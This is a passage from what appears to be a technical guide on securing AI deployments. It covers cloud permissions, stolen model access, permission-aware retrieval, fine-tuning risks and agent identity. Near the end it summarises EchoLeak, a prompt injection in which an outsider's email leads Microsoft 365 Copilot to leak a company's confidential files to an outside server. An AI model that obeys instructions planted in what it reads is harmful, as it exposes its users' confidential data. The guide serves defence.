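  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "CallOneModelThroughItsFilter",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-west-1::foundation-model/MODEL-ID",
      "Condition": {
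        "ArnEquals": {
          "bedrock:GuardrailIdentifier": "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-west-1:111122223333:guardrail/FILTER-ID:3"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "UseThatFilter",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "bedrock:ApplyGuardrail",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-west-1:111122223333:guardrail/FILTER-ID"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement allows calls to one model in one region, and only if the request specifies version 3 of the retailer's guardrail (Bedrock's term for a configurable filter on prompts and answers). This condition follows a pattern in AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock*. The second statement lets the agent apply that guardrail but not edit it.

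Default deny blocks any action that isn't explicitly allowed, so the agent can't start batch jobs, fine-tune models or check whether logging is on. It also can't use a Bedrock API key, which requires the `bedrock:CallWithBearerToken` permission. The policy leaves out streaming, so answers arrive whole instead of word by word. Permissions for tickets, documents, orders and refunds belong in other policies.

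If another policy on the agent's role allows every Bedrock action, this one restricts nothing. The retailer can guard against that with an organisation-wide service control policy (SCP), which limits what the role's other policies can allow. AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* includes one that denies access to every model except those on a list.

Braintrust, which sells tools for testing AI applications, reports that calls to Amazon's Nova models fail unless the policy names both the model and its inference profile, a setting that routes requests between regions. A developer might respond by replacing the resource with an asterisk, but that would allow every model, so it is better to name both resources.

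A company could instead allow all models except those it doesn't want used, but it would have to keep finding and blocking new ways to call them. An example policy in AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock* denies three actions to block ordinary, streaming and batch use of a single model. AWS also has a second Bedrock service whose permissions start with `bedrock-mantle`, so a rule that denies only `bedrock:` actions does not cover it.

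### Who may change the filters and logs

Requiring calls to go through a guardrail achieves little if the people or programs it restricts can edit it. The policy above names a fixed version of the guardrail, so changing the draft doesn't affect the agent until someone also edits the policy. The retailer should give permission to edit the guardrail and permission to edit the policy to different people.

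AWS can now apply guardrails across a whole organisation, according to Sonrai Security's *Enforcing AI Governance Across AWS Organizations*. Previously, anyone with direct access to a model could call it without a guardrail unless the customer had written a condition like the one above. Central enforcement protects teams that forget the condition, but makes permission to remove the central setting more dangerous.

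Bedrock does not log prompts and answers by default. When a customer turns logging on, the logs contain what users typed before any filtering, and AWS advises treating them as sensitive. AWS suggests three separate roles, none of which the agent needs: one for reading redacted logs, one for reading the originals, and one for managing the redaction rules without being able to decrypt the logs.

### Jobs that run under a role

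A training job may run for hours after the person who started it has logged off, so it usually has its own service role. Notebooks, which are documents that run code, and hosted agents often have their own roles too. Anyone who can start such a job and choose its code or data can use the role's permissions, as in the invented example of the reporting job that could expose payroll data.

Suppose a retailer's employee can't open customers' complaint letters, but can start fine-tuning jobs under a role that reads every file. The employee could train a model on the letters and then question it about them. The repair has three parts:

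- The service role may read only the chosen training files and write only to one output location.
- The employee may hand only that role to the training service. AWS calls this permission `iam:PassRole` and requires it for fine-tuning, model imports and batch jobs, among others.
- The role's trust policy, which states who may take on the role, accepts only Bedrock, and only for customisation jobs in the retailer's account. This prevents Bedrock from becoming a confused deputy for another customer.

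Restricting `iam:PassRole` does not help if an employee can edit a job that already has a powerful role. In Bedrock, for instance, changing an existing agent's action groups (sets of tools it can call) does not require `iam:PassRole`. The right to edit a job or agent should therefore be granted as carefully as the right to create one.

According to Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM*, a notebook in Colab Enterprise can run with its user's credentials and have the same access as that user. The user gains no extra permissions from a role, but any code pasted into the notebook can do everything the user can.

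### Research on over-broad defaults

Cloud providers often create service roles automatically, and a role with broad permissions is less likely to break a customer's first project. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* (2025) found that the quick set-up for SageMaker, AWS's service for building and running models, created a role that could read and write files in every storage bucket in the account. The default roles for Glue and EMR, two AWS data-processing services, had full access to every bucket.

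Some of those buckets held scripts and templates that other services later ran, occasionally with administrator permissions, so a role meant for one service could change what another did. Aqua Security demonstrated this with a model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. SageMaker ran code that came with the model, and the code used the default role to alter Glue's scripts.

AWS narrowed the SageMaker and EMR defaults to the buckets involved in set-up and restricted the permissions it grants to new Glue roles. It maintained that the services were operating as expected. It also emailed affected customers, because the new defaults do not change their existing roles. Tenable's 2026 data suggest that many overprivileged roles remain.

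Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found similar faults in Google's Vertex AI. In November 2024, its researchers used the permission to run custom jobs to gain access to "all data services in the project" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2024). They also showed that one malicious model, once deployed, could copy out the project's other fine-tuned models. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* warns that a thief could use the stolen files to reproduce a company's tuning. SC Media reported that Google had fixed both faults.

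In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported a related problem. The team deployed an agent on Vertex AI with a tool that exposed the credentials the agent ran under. These credentials belonged to a service agent, an identity that Google creates and manages. This identity could by default read every storage bucket in the customer's project, and it could also download restricted software images belonging to Google. The agent's access token also covered Gmail and Google Drive, but the identity lacked the further permissions needed to open them.

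Google revised its documentation to explain which identities the service uses, and it changed the deployment process that the researchers had used. It also confirmed that other controls prevent the service agent from altering the production images. It recommended that customers replace the default identity with their own service account, whose permissions they can limit to what the agent needs. This is a good fix, but customers have to know about it and make the change themselves. XM Cyber, another security company, separately found two ways for a user with minimal permissions to take over highly privileged service agents in Vertex AI.

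Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a fault that attackers could exploit without any permissions in the victim's project. When a developer uploaded a model without choosing a storage bucket, Google's Python software picked one with a predictable name. An outsider who knew the project's ID, which is often public, could hijack the upload and run code inside Google's serving infrastructure, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in June. Google completed its fix in version 1.148.0, released on 15 April 2026. Developers should upgrade and can also name a bucket they own.

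These companies sell products that detect excessive permissions, and they demonstrated the faults in test environments. They showed that the defaults were too broad but did not estimate how often attackers used them. Unit 42 saw no exploitation of the upload fault.

### Stolen access and the bill for it

Someone who steals a credential that can call models can use the models for free or sell the access. Sysdig, a cloud security company, described such thefts in May 2024 and named them "LLMjacking". Attackers had entered a victim's systems through an unpatched web application, taken cloud credentials, tried them on ten AI services and checked whether the victim was logging prompts. Sysdig estimated that, in the worst case, such a theft could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day, if the thief used the full quota for an expensive model in several regions. In September 2024, its worst-case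 estimate for a newer model was more than $100,000 a day.

Microsoft took legal action over a similar trade. In February 2025 it named four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as members of a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group gathered customers' credentials from public sources, altered what the AI services would do and resold access to them. Buyers made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. A customer whose credentials are stolen may therefore have to explain the content that others generated, as well as pay for their usage.

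Suppose a thief steals the invented retailer's credential at 8 pm on Friday and nobody notices until 8 am on Monday, 60 hours later. The thief sends 2 million tokens and receives 200,000 each minute. At invented prices of $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received, this costs $6 + $3 = $9 a minute, or $540 an hour.

| Control | Calculation | Bill by Monday morning |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 60 × $540 | $32,400 |
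| Shut-off at $200, using billing data that arrives eight hours late | $200 + 8 × $540 | $4,520 |
| Cap of $200 per calendar day, checked before each call | 4 × $200 | At most $800 |

The last figure covers Friday to Monday and includes the agent's legitimate use. An email-only budget alert belongs in the first row if nobody reads email at the weekend.

The retailer could put a gateway between the agent and the model to check spending before each call. Only the gateway should then hold the `bedrock:InvokeModel` permission, so that a thief with the agent's credential can't bypass it. But a thief could use up the day's allowance in about 22 minutes, and the agent would then stop answering customers until midnight. Separate allowances for each agent would keep the other agents running.

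Permissions also affect the size of the bill. If the stolen credential worked for every model, the thief could choose one that costs five times as much and spend $162,000 over the same weekend. The policy for one model prevents this. AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock Agents* also shows how to deny access to premium-priced service tiers, though neither rule limits the number of calls. Customers can make theft less likely by using short-lived credentials and blocking the creation and use of long-lived Bedrock API keys. AWS supplies an organisation-wide policy for blocking these keys.

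### Weights, encryption keys and copy rights

When the retailer calls another company's proprietary model through Bedrock, it never receives the weights, so a thief can't copy them with the retailer's credentials. A thief could copy the weights if the retailer stores an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, or fine-tunes a model of its own. Cancelling the stolen credentials wouldn't get the copy back, and the thief could run it without the cloud's filters, logs or spending cap.

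Encryption adds a second permission check, because a reader needs access to both the file and the key. AWS suggests one key for the training data and another for the finished model. The role that trains the model can use both. The role that answers prompts can decrypt only the model, and only through Bedrock, so it can't use the key to read a copied file elsewhere. After training, the customer can withdraw the training role's access to the model key. Microsoft's Foundry also supports customer-managed keys but doesn't require them.

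None of this protects a model from people who can already use both permissions, and there may be more of them than are on the official list. Suppose two of the retailer's employees have permission to copy its fine-tuned model. The weights are also stored in a bucket that a notebook role can read and decrypt, and 19 analysts can start notebooks under that role. Three administrators could add themselves to the bucket's policy and the key's policy. If nobody is in more than one group, 24 people can obtain the weights.

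Removing the notebook role's access to the bucket and key cuts the number to five. The administrators are harder to remove because someone must be able to repair a faulty policy. The retailer can require a second person to approve changes to either policy, so no administrator can copy the model alone.

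## Controlling which data a model can show to whom

People who can't copy a model can still query it, and its answers may include material from documents they aren't allowed to open. Suppose a clerk at the invented retailer uses the support agent to draft replies to customers. The clerk is allowed to read 2,000 of the 50,000 internal documents. The rest include payroll reports, supplier contracts and legal advice. The agent should search only the documents the clerk is allowed to read. But it searches an index of copies, and permissions on the originals don't automatically apply to copies.

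### Where permissions go missing

Document stores usually give each file an access control list (ACL), which names the people and groups who may open it. To prepare files for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called an indexer copies them, splits them into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system converts the question into a vector too, finds the passages with the closest vectors and puts them in the model's prompt. The system can lose the ACL at any of these steps, or later if it saves the passages it found.

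| Step | Permission error | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The indexer stores the text without the ACL | Copy the ACL with the text |
| Splitting | The ACL stays with the whole document, and the passages have none | Write the ACL onto every passage |
| Search | The search runs with the application's permissions | Send the clerk's verified identity with each query |
| Caching | The clerk receives a stored answer that the system prepared for a manager | Check the clerk's access to the answer's sources |
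| Memory | The agent recalls a fact from a restricted file while helping someone else | Keep a separate memory for each user |
| Answer | The clerk sends the answer to a customer who may not read its sources | Check everyone who will receive the answer |

To read ACLs from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, Microsoft's indexer needs full control of every site unless an administrator limits it to chosen ones. The retailer should set that limit, because a thief with the indexer's credential could read documents without going through the search filter.

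Missing access metadata can hide a passage or expose it. Under Microsoft's scheme, a passage without its ACL is hidden from the people who should see it, so somebody will probably complain. But Microsoft warns that if the customer relies on sensitivity labels (tags such as "Confidential") and the indexer fails to copy them onto each passage, the search does not filter those passages. Users may then see passages they shouldn't, and they are unlikely to report it.

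The search service also needs the user's identity. Early preview versions of Microsoft's permission filter could return every document if the application sent no user token. Since November 2025, Microsoft has returned only public documents in that case. AWS's managed knowledge bases filter by an email address that the application supplies, and AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* calls this "not a security boundary" because the service can't verify the address. The retailer's application should take the address from the clerk's login, not from the model. A new clerk who is given a former manager's address could also see the documents that the manager was allowed to see.

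*SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy risks in RAG, reports that vectors made from text can leak the information in it, despite a common belief that they obscure it. The index that stores them therefore needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive document in it.

### Filtering before the search or after it

If the system searches all 50,000 documents and then removes the results the clerk can't read, there may be nothing left. Suppose a search returns 20 passages from different documents, and a document's relevance is unrelated to whether the clerk may read it. The clerk can read 2,000 of the 50,000 documents, so each passage has a 4% chance of being readable, and the clerk gets 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 readable passages on average. The probability of getting none is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%, even if dozens of the documents the clerk can read would have helped.

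Clerks mostly ask about their own work, so the real average would probably be higher. But a question about pay might match 20 payroll files more closely than the handbook page that gives the pay dates, and the clerk would get no answer.

The system could fetch more passages, but it would need 74 for a 95% chance of at least one readable passage, and 500 to get 20 on average. This takes longer and brings more forbidden text into the application. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering after the search as insufficient alone, because if the filter fails, nothing else keeps forbidden passages from reaching the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG, cites a study by Namboothiri in which this method exposed unauthorized material in 86.1% of ordinary queries. That share depends heavily on how much each user may read. For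 the clerk, a search for 20 passages would fetch something forbidden almost every time.

Filtering before or during the search avoids both problems. The search considers only passages whose ACL includes the clerk, so it can fill all 20 places with passages the clerk can read. *Protection Is Not One Event* also reports a test in which access rules inside the database reduced leakage between customers from 0.2% of queries to none in 1,000. If the test ran 1,000 queries on each version, the difference is two leaks versus none, which could be chance. A better reason to prefer this method is that a mistake in the application can't expose passages the database never returned. The method still relies on correct ACLs.

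Filtering first also has drawbacks. Vector databases search quickly by following links between similar passages, but they slow down or miss good matches when the reader is allowed to see only a few of those passages. A company can build a separate index for each role, but as *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) points out, it then stores 12 copies of a passage that 12 roles share. The paper also notes that filtering afterwards is more efficient for people who are allowed to read most of the collection. A director with access to 45,000 of the retailer's documents would be allowed to read about 20 of the 23 passages a search returned.

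Changing an ACL can also require many updates. If a folder holds 300 documents of 40 passages each, adding one colleague by name means updating 12,000 passages. If the ACL names a group instead, the retailer can add the colleague to the group without changing the passages. Microsoft recommends groups for reasons like this.

A company can combine these methods. The worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* filters by ACL during the search, checks the results again before they reach the model, and keeps the most restricted documents in a separate index. The retailer could put legal advice and payroll in an index that the support agent has no permission to query.

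### Permission changes that reach the index late

Suppose the retailer updates its index at 2 am each night, and a clerk moves to another team at 9 am. If the index relies on the old ACLs, the clerk can keep finding the old team's documents for another 17 hours.

SharePoint files usually inherit permissions from the folder or site that contains them. Microsoft's indexer detects changes to a file's own permissions the next time it runs, but it doesn't detect changes to the folder's permissions until someone requests a refresh. An administrator could restrict access to a folder of supplier contracts without realizing that the index kept serving them to people who had lost access. Whoever changes folder permissions should therefore trigger the refresh as part of the same procedure.

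For several sources, including SharePoint and Google Drive, AWS filters results by the copied ACLs and then checks with the source that the user still has access to each one. According to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, a change in SharePoint typically takes effect within about two minutes. The live check can only remove results, so someone who has just gained access to a document may have to wait for the next update to find it. AWS does not run this check on files in its own storage service, because the customer supplies their ACLs and there is no other record to consult.

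When a check fails, AWS withholds the document. This is the right default, but the user may get an incomplete answer without realising it. *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base adds APIs and console support* (2026) announced tools in September that let customers check which permissions the index holds for a document.

Customers can also avoid copying ACLs. For those who need SharePoint's full permission system, Microsoft recommends sending each query to SharePoint, which applies its current permissions and labels. The agent then depends on SharePoint's availability and search quality.

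### Stored answers, memories and other readers

Many systems save money by storing answers and reusing them for similar questions. If a manager asks about next year's prices and the clerk asks the same thing an hour later, a shared cache may give the clerk an answer based on managers' files. The permission filter never runs, because the system doesn't search again. The retailer could keep a separate cache for each user, though this would save less money. It could also store each answer with a list of its sources and reuse the answer only for people who can currently read all of them.

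An agent's memory raises the same problem over a longer period. A note such as "the supplier will raise prices in March" has no ACL and looks harmless, even if it came from a confidential contract. The agent could record each note's sources and show the note only to users who can access all of them. But a note that summarises other notes would inherit all their sources, and eventually hardly anyone would be allowed to see such summaries. Separate memories for each user that expire after a set time are easier to manage.

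The person who asks may not be the only one who reads the answer. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, propose a stricter rule: everyone involved in an exchange must have permission to read everything the model uses. If *P* is the set of participants and *S* the set of source documents, the system may proceed only if

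*P* ⊆ ACL(*d*) for every document *d* in *S*

Suppose customers can read 150 of the retailer's documents, all of them public help articles. When the clerk asks for a draft reply to a customer, the agent should search those 150, not the 2,000 the clerk can read. If the reply needs another document, the agent can ask the clerk to approve that document before the model reads it. Bhatt and colleagues show that approving only the finished draft is weaker, because the user may miss a leak. In their example, a confidential revenue figure appears in a reply disguised as the date of a proposed meeting, and the user sees nothing wrong.

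Even this rule doesn't cover conclusions that a model draws from several permitted documents. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that models can infer sensitive information from harmless-looking fragments. A clerk who may read both the staff rota and the list of cancelled building passes might learn who is about to lose their job. A person could infer the same thing, but a model does it faster. The retailer could restrict one of the two documents, but someone would have to anticipate the combination.

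The filter has to run before the text reaches the prompt. A model can instead be told who the user is and which subjects to avoid, but *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cautions that models can appear to follow such instructions and then fail on real data or detailed policies.

### Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Even a perfect filter enforces bad permissions along with good ones. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, can search a user's email and the organisation's files. According to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*, which summarises guidance Microsoft updated in August 2026, Copilot shows only organisational data the user can already access.

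Many employees can access more than anyone intended. Suppose a manager at the retailer once shared a redundancy plan with the whole company because it was quicker than choosing names. For years nobody opened it because employees didn't know it existed. Then an employee asks the assistant whether any jobs are at risk, and it finds the plan. The employee already had permission to read the file, so the filter is working correctly. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 news report that customers had discovered Copilot could let them read HR documents and the chief executive's emails.

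The fault lies in the permissions and predates AI, but many companies were unknowingly relying on files being hard to find. An assistant that searches by meaning removes that protection for every file at once, so Collab365 treats a review of oversharing as part of introducing Copilot. The retailer could start with files that the whole company can open, look among them for payroll, legal and personnel matters, and ask the owners who needs access to each one.

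Microsoft also offers controls for companies that have not yet corrected their permissions, and for files that people may read but an AI should not process. Administrators can set data loss prevention (DLP) policies that keep files and emails with certain sensitivity labels out of Copilot. Users then see a message that a policy has restricted some content. Administrators can also search past prompts and answers to find out what Copilot has revealed. However, these label-based policies don't protect unlabeled files, and a file that a careless employee shared too widely may well have no label.

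In early 2026, DLP policies failed to stop Copilot Chat from summarising emails labelled confidential, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026). Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft traced it to a code error. It affected messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft told CyberGuy that users had written these messages themselves. *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (TechRadar) adds that sent messages presumably also included the incoming emails they replied to.

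The fault therefore broke a rule about what Copilot may process, and the reports don't describe one employee reading another's mail. That is less serious than a failure of the ACLs, but a confidential passage in a summary can easily end up in a document with more readers. The fault was also hard to notice. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* is by an administrator in an affected organisation who didn't spot it at first. The administrator then tested a working policy with a labelled email about an invented project, and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents. Companies can repeat this test regularly with their own email.

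### Why fine-tuned models lose document permissions

Retrieval keeps documents separate until a user asks a question, so the system can still leave out those the user isn't allowed to see. Fine-tuning uses all the training documents to adjust one shared set of weights, so the system can no longer remove a single passage or check its ACL when the model answers. The model may repeat a restricted document word for word, or paraphrase it in a way that a text-matching filter would miss.

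Differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise, limits how much a model can reveal about any single document. For a privacy setting ε, removing one document changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. Bhatt and colleagues object that company secrets usually run through many documents. For *k* documents, the limit becomes *e*^(*k*ε). With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.6 for one document. For 40 documents about the same takeover, it is *e*²⁰, or roughly 485 million, which is too large to offer practical protection. Adding enough noise to protect all 40 would probably make the training useless.

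Bhatt and colleagues instead apply their rule to the training data, so a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training set. This is secure, but adding restricted documents to the training set reduces the number of people who may use the model. Suppose all 500 of the retailer's employees can read the clerk's 2,000 documents, and 90 managers can also read another 10,000. The retailer can train a model on the 2,000 documents for all employees, or on all 12,000 for only the 90 managers.

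If the administrator expresses no preference, the paper's method chooses a group of people and a set of documents that everyone in the group may read, aiming for the most person–document pairs. Finding the best combination is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case, so the method tries each existing ACL as a starting point. In the invented example, it would choose the managers' model (90 × 12,000 = 1,080,000 pairs) over the general one (500 × 2,000 = 1,000,000) and leave the other 410 employees without a model. The paper suggests giving some people or documents more weight, and the retailer would need to do so. Neither model could help write replies to customers, because customers are not allowed to read the training documents.

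Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, its service for fine-tuning on company documents. According to Microsoft, if someone deletes or changes the original data, the model stays the same unless an administrator adjusts the permission on it. Under the rule for fine-tuning, a clerk who loses access to one document should lose access to the whole model, whereas in retrieval the clerk would lose only that document. Tuning also creates more copies to protect, since the service may keep snapshots of the training files for up to two years, according to Microsoft's *Customize Copilot for your organization with Copilot Tuning*. Deleting the tuned agent deletes its model and snapshot.

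### Separate adapters for each access level

Adapters are a cheaper way to control access than training a complete model for each group of readers. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds while leaving the main model unchanged. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate adapter on each domain, its term for a set of records with the same access rules. Software outside the model identifies the user and switches on only the adapters that the user's permissions allow.

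They tested this on two small open-weight models with five public datasets. Separation was good when each user had access to one domain. On four of the datasets, statistical tests to identify which domain's adapter was active scored 0.93 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guesswork. On the fifth, whose domains closely resembled each other, scores for one of the models, Llama, ranged from 0.77 to 1.00 depending on the test.

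Users with access to several domains are harder to serve. The table compares three methods for Llama on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when a user had access to two domains. The accuracy gap is the difference between a permitted adapter's score on its own domain's questions and the score of an adapter for other domains.

| Method | Accuracy gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on both adapters | 0.20 | Little computation, but performance collapses beyond two domains |
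| Merge the adapters beforehand | 0.18 | Performance falls as the number of domains grows |
| Train a new adapter on both domains | 0.59 | One training run for each combination of domains |

The gaps are small mostly because the combined adapters interfere with each other and answer badly even on permitted subjects. Training a new adapter for each combination works best, but ten domains have up to 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations. If the retailer's staff fall into 12 groups with different permissions, it needs only 12 adapters, but it must do more training whenever a document moves between domains. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach doesn't handle deep, overlapping hierarchies, which are common in real companies.

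*PermDoRA* (2026) later found weaker separation when it tested adapters for three SimpleQA subjects with a Llama model. The average score for telling domains apart was 0.65, and the average accuracy gap was 0.12. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the set-ups differ. A low score makes it harder for an outside auditor to confirm that the system switched on the right adapter, but it doesn't prove a leak, since an adapter can't reveal a document it wasn't trained on.

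The security of this approach therefore depends on sorting the training data correctly and on the software selecting the right adapter. Jayaraman and colleagues also tried controlling access through the prompt and found it ineffective. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge from general ability inside a single set of weights without damaging the model.

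Bhatt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning embeds specialist knowledge better than retrieval and shortens prompts, so some companies will accept these drawbacks, but the retailer probably shouldn't. It could fine-tune a model on approved sample replies to teach it the company's style, and use retrieval for restricted information, because it can then withdraw a single document.

### Asana's exposure of data between customers

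Companies that share an online service also depend on the provider to keep their data separate. Asana, which sells project-management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 to let customers query their Asana data from AI tools. On 4 June the company discovered a bug in the server that could have let its users see other organisations' information. Lyons reported in The Register that Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June.

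UpGuard (2025), a security company, reports that the exposure did not result from an outside attack and that the types of data a user might see, including projects, teams and tasks, depended on that user's own permissions. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the tool leaked data for a month before Asana fixed it. Asana described the interruption as maintenance in its public status notices, and Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025) reports that Asana informed customers on 16 June, 12 days after finding the bug. Asana advised them to check their logs and report any information that belonged to someone else.

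Asana did not explain the coding error, so outsiders can't say which check failed. In general, a shared service must check the organisation as well as the user. A rule that lets a user read tasks is dangerous if it doesn't specify whose tasks. The service should take the organisation from the user's login and apply it to every query, cache entry and stored memory. Separate indexes for each organisation would add a barrier if a developer forgot the check. Asana's customers couldn't have prevented the fault with their own ACLs, and could only decide whether to connect their data and how much of it.

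### EchoLeak and the limits of read permissions

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak a company's data even though Copilot retrieved only what the user was allowed to read. An outsider could send an employee an email containing a prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with confidential material from the employee's own files. The email's instructions could make the model include that material in its answer in a form that caused the employee's software to send it to an outside server without a click. Several filters failed to stop this.

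Researchers at Aim Security found the fault in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and said there was no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

In EchoLeak, the employee was correctly allowed to open the file. But read permissions don't control whose text may influence the model while the file is in the prompt, or where the model's answer may be sent. Narrower permissions would have reduced what Copilot could disclose, but employees need some confidential files to do their jobs, and any of those could still have leaked.

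Blocking automatic connections to outside servers closes one route for leaks but leaves others open, as the disguised meeting date in Bhatt and colleagues' example shows. A company can also keep outsiders' text away from confidential material, and Microsoft now offers a policy that excludes external emails from what Copilot uses. This makes the assistant less helpful, because it can't compare a supplier's offer with the internal budget.

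Bhatt and colleagues' rule would be stricter if the system counted the author of each retrieved text as a participant. The system could then put an outsider's email and a confidential file in the same prompt only if the employee approved that file. For the retailer, whose tickets all come from outsiders, this would have the same effect as David C's advice to lower a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text. The agent would search only the 150 public articles while handling a ticket.

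## Giving each agent its own identity and credentials

The retailer can restrict its support agent to the 150 public articles only if the search service recognises the agent as a separate principal. If the agent logs in as the clerk, it gets access to the clerk's 2,000 documents. Yet lending it the clerk's password is the quickest way to get it working. NIST argues in *Back to the Future* that early agent projects, in the rush to show results, are repeating old mistakes by sharing credentials, using keys that never expire and granting access too broadly.

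### Four ways for an agent to log in

| How the agent logs in | Who appears in the log | What a thief gains | How the company withdraws access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's password or session | The user | Whatever the user can do | Change the password and end every session, which also interrupts the user |
| A shared service account | The account, whichever program used it | The combined permissions of all the programs that share it | Disable the account, which stops all of them |
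| A static API key | The key, or the account behind it | Whatever the key allows, until someone revokes it | Revoke the key and replace it in every program that uses it |
| Its own workload identity, with short-lived tokens | The agent | The agent's permissions until the token expires, or nothing if the token also requires a key the thief lacks | Disable the identity, though existing tokens may work until they expire |

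Suppose the retailer's agent uses the clerk's password and refunds $900 by mistake. The payment log records the refund under the clerk's name, and the clerk has no way to prove that the agent made it. The log would look the same if the clerk had stolen the money. NIST considers this problem especially serious for payments and health records, where an organisation must be able to prove who did what.

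The same thing happens when a developer runs an agent on a laptop under the developer's own account. The agent can do everything the developer can, and its credentials often sit in local files. NIST suggests confining such agents to a sandbox, where they can run code without reaching the rest of the machine. MCP's elicitation function lets an agent ask its user for more information, so people may also hand over a password in the middle of a task. MCP's rules warn against using elicitation for anything sensitive.

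A shared service account hides which program acted. If the support agent, a stock-forecasting program and a newsletter tool all use one account, anyone who steals the newsletter tool's credentials can issue refunds. The retailer can't shut out the thief without also stopping customer support.

A static API key doesn't prove who is using it, and NIST notes that people leave keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. On many services, a key also gives broad access with no way to narrow it. NIST describes keys in general this way, but some services let customers restrict a key to certain actions.

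In the fourth method, the agent has a workload identity, which a platform issues to a running program. The program proves this identity through its environment instead of with a stored password. This improves the log and makes stolen credentials less useful, but it doesn't narrow the agent's permissions, so an agent with an administrator's role is still dangerous.

### From registration to the first token

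The retailer first registers the agent with a name, a purpose and an owner. The platform then needs evidence that a program requesting the agent's credentials is the agent. It checks where the program is running, a process called attestation, because a stored password can't provide this evidence.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming programs and giving them credentials, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE first verifies the machine's identity, for instance using a statement signed by the cloud provider, and then the program's, using what the operating system or container manager reports about it. As TrueFoundry's *Agent Governance with SPIFFE and SPIRE* explains, the agent then receives a short-lived identity document that renews automatically, so nobody has to create and distribute a secret.

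An identity check can't distinguish between two programs that can present the same evidence. Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation* points out that any process on a Google virtual machine can fetch the machine's identity token. If the retailer ran the newsletter tool on the same machine as the support agent, either could present itself as the other. To prevent this, the retailer could give the agent its own machine or use a check that examines each process.

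A SPIFFE identity is a name formatted like a web address, for example `spiffe://retailer.example/support-agent`. The usual credential is a certificate that contains this name and a public key and is signed by an authority that other services trust. The agent keeps the matching private key and uses it to prove that the certificate is its own.

Cloud federation does a similar job between companies. The agent's home cloud gives it a signed token that identifies its workload. The agent exchanges this token for an access token at another service, which the customer has set up to trust the home cloud's signature. On AWS, a program can request an identity token for a named outside service. The token lasts 300 seconds in the example in AWS's *GetWebIdentityToken*, and no token can outlast the session used to request it.

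The retailer could use federation to call a model without storing a key. *Workload Identity Federation*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how customers write rules that match a workload's token to a service account. The resulting access token lasts between 60 seconds and 24 hours, with a default of one hour. Its default scope gives the same access as an API key for the whole workspace, so a thief who stole a token with that scope could do as much with it as with the key until the token expired.

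### Binding a token to its holder

Someone who steals a bearer token can use it from another computer until the token expires. Engineers can prevent this by binding the token to a private key that is never sent with it.

Mutual TLS is one way to tie an access token to the client it was issued to. TLS is the encryption behind secure websites, and normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. The token issuer puts a fingerprint of the client's certificate into the access token. The receiving service compares it with the fingerprint of the certificate on the current connection and rejects the token if they differ.

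This is awkward when a gateway or proxy ends the encrypted connection before the request reaches its destination, because the final service never sees the client's certificate. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) moves the proof into the request itself. The agent signs a small statement for each request, and the service accepts the token only if:

- the token contains the fingerprint of the public key that verifies the signature
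- the statement names this request's method and address
- the statement refers to this token
- the statement is recent

A thief who copies a token from a log can't sign a new statement without the agent's private key. Copying an old signed statement along with the token is of little use, because the statement works only briefly and for the same request. Neither protection works if the thief also copies the private key. Specialised hardware can prevent the key from being copied, but someone who controls the agent can still make it sign requests.

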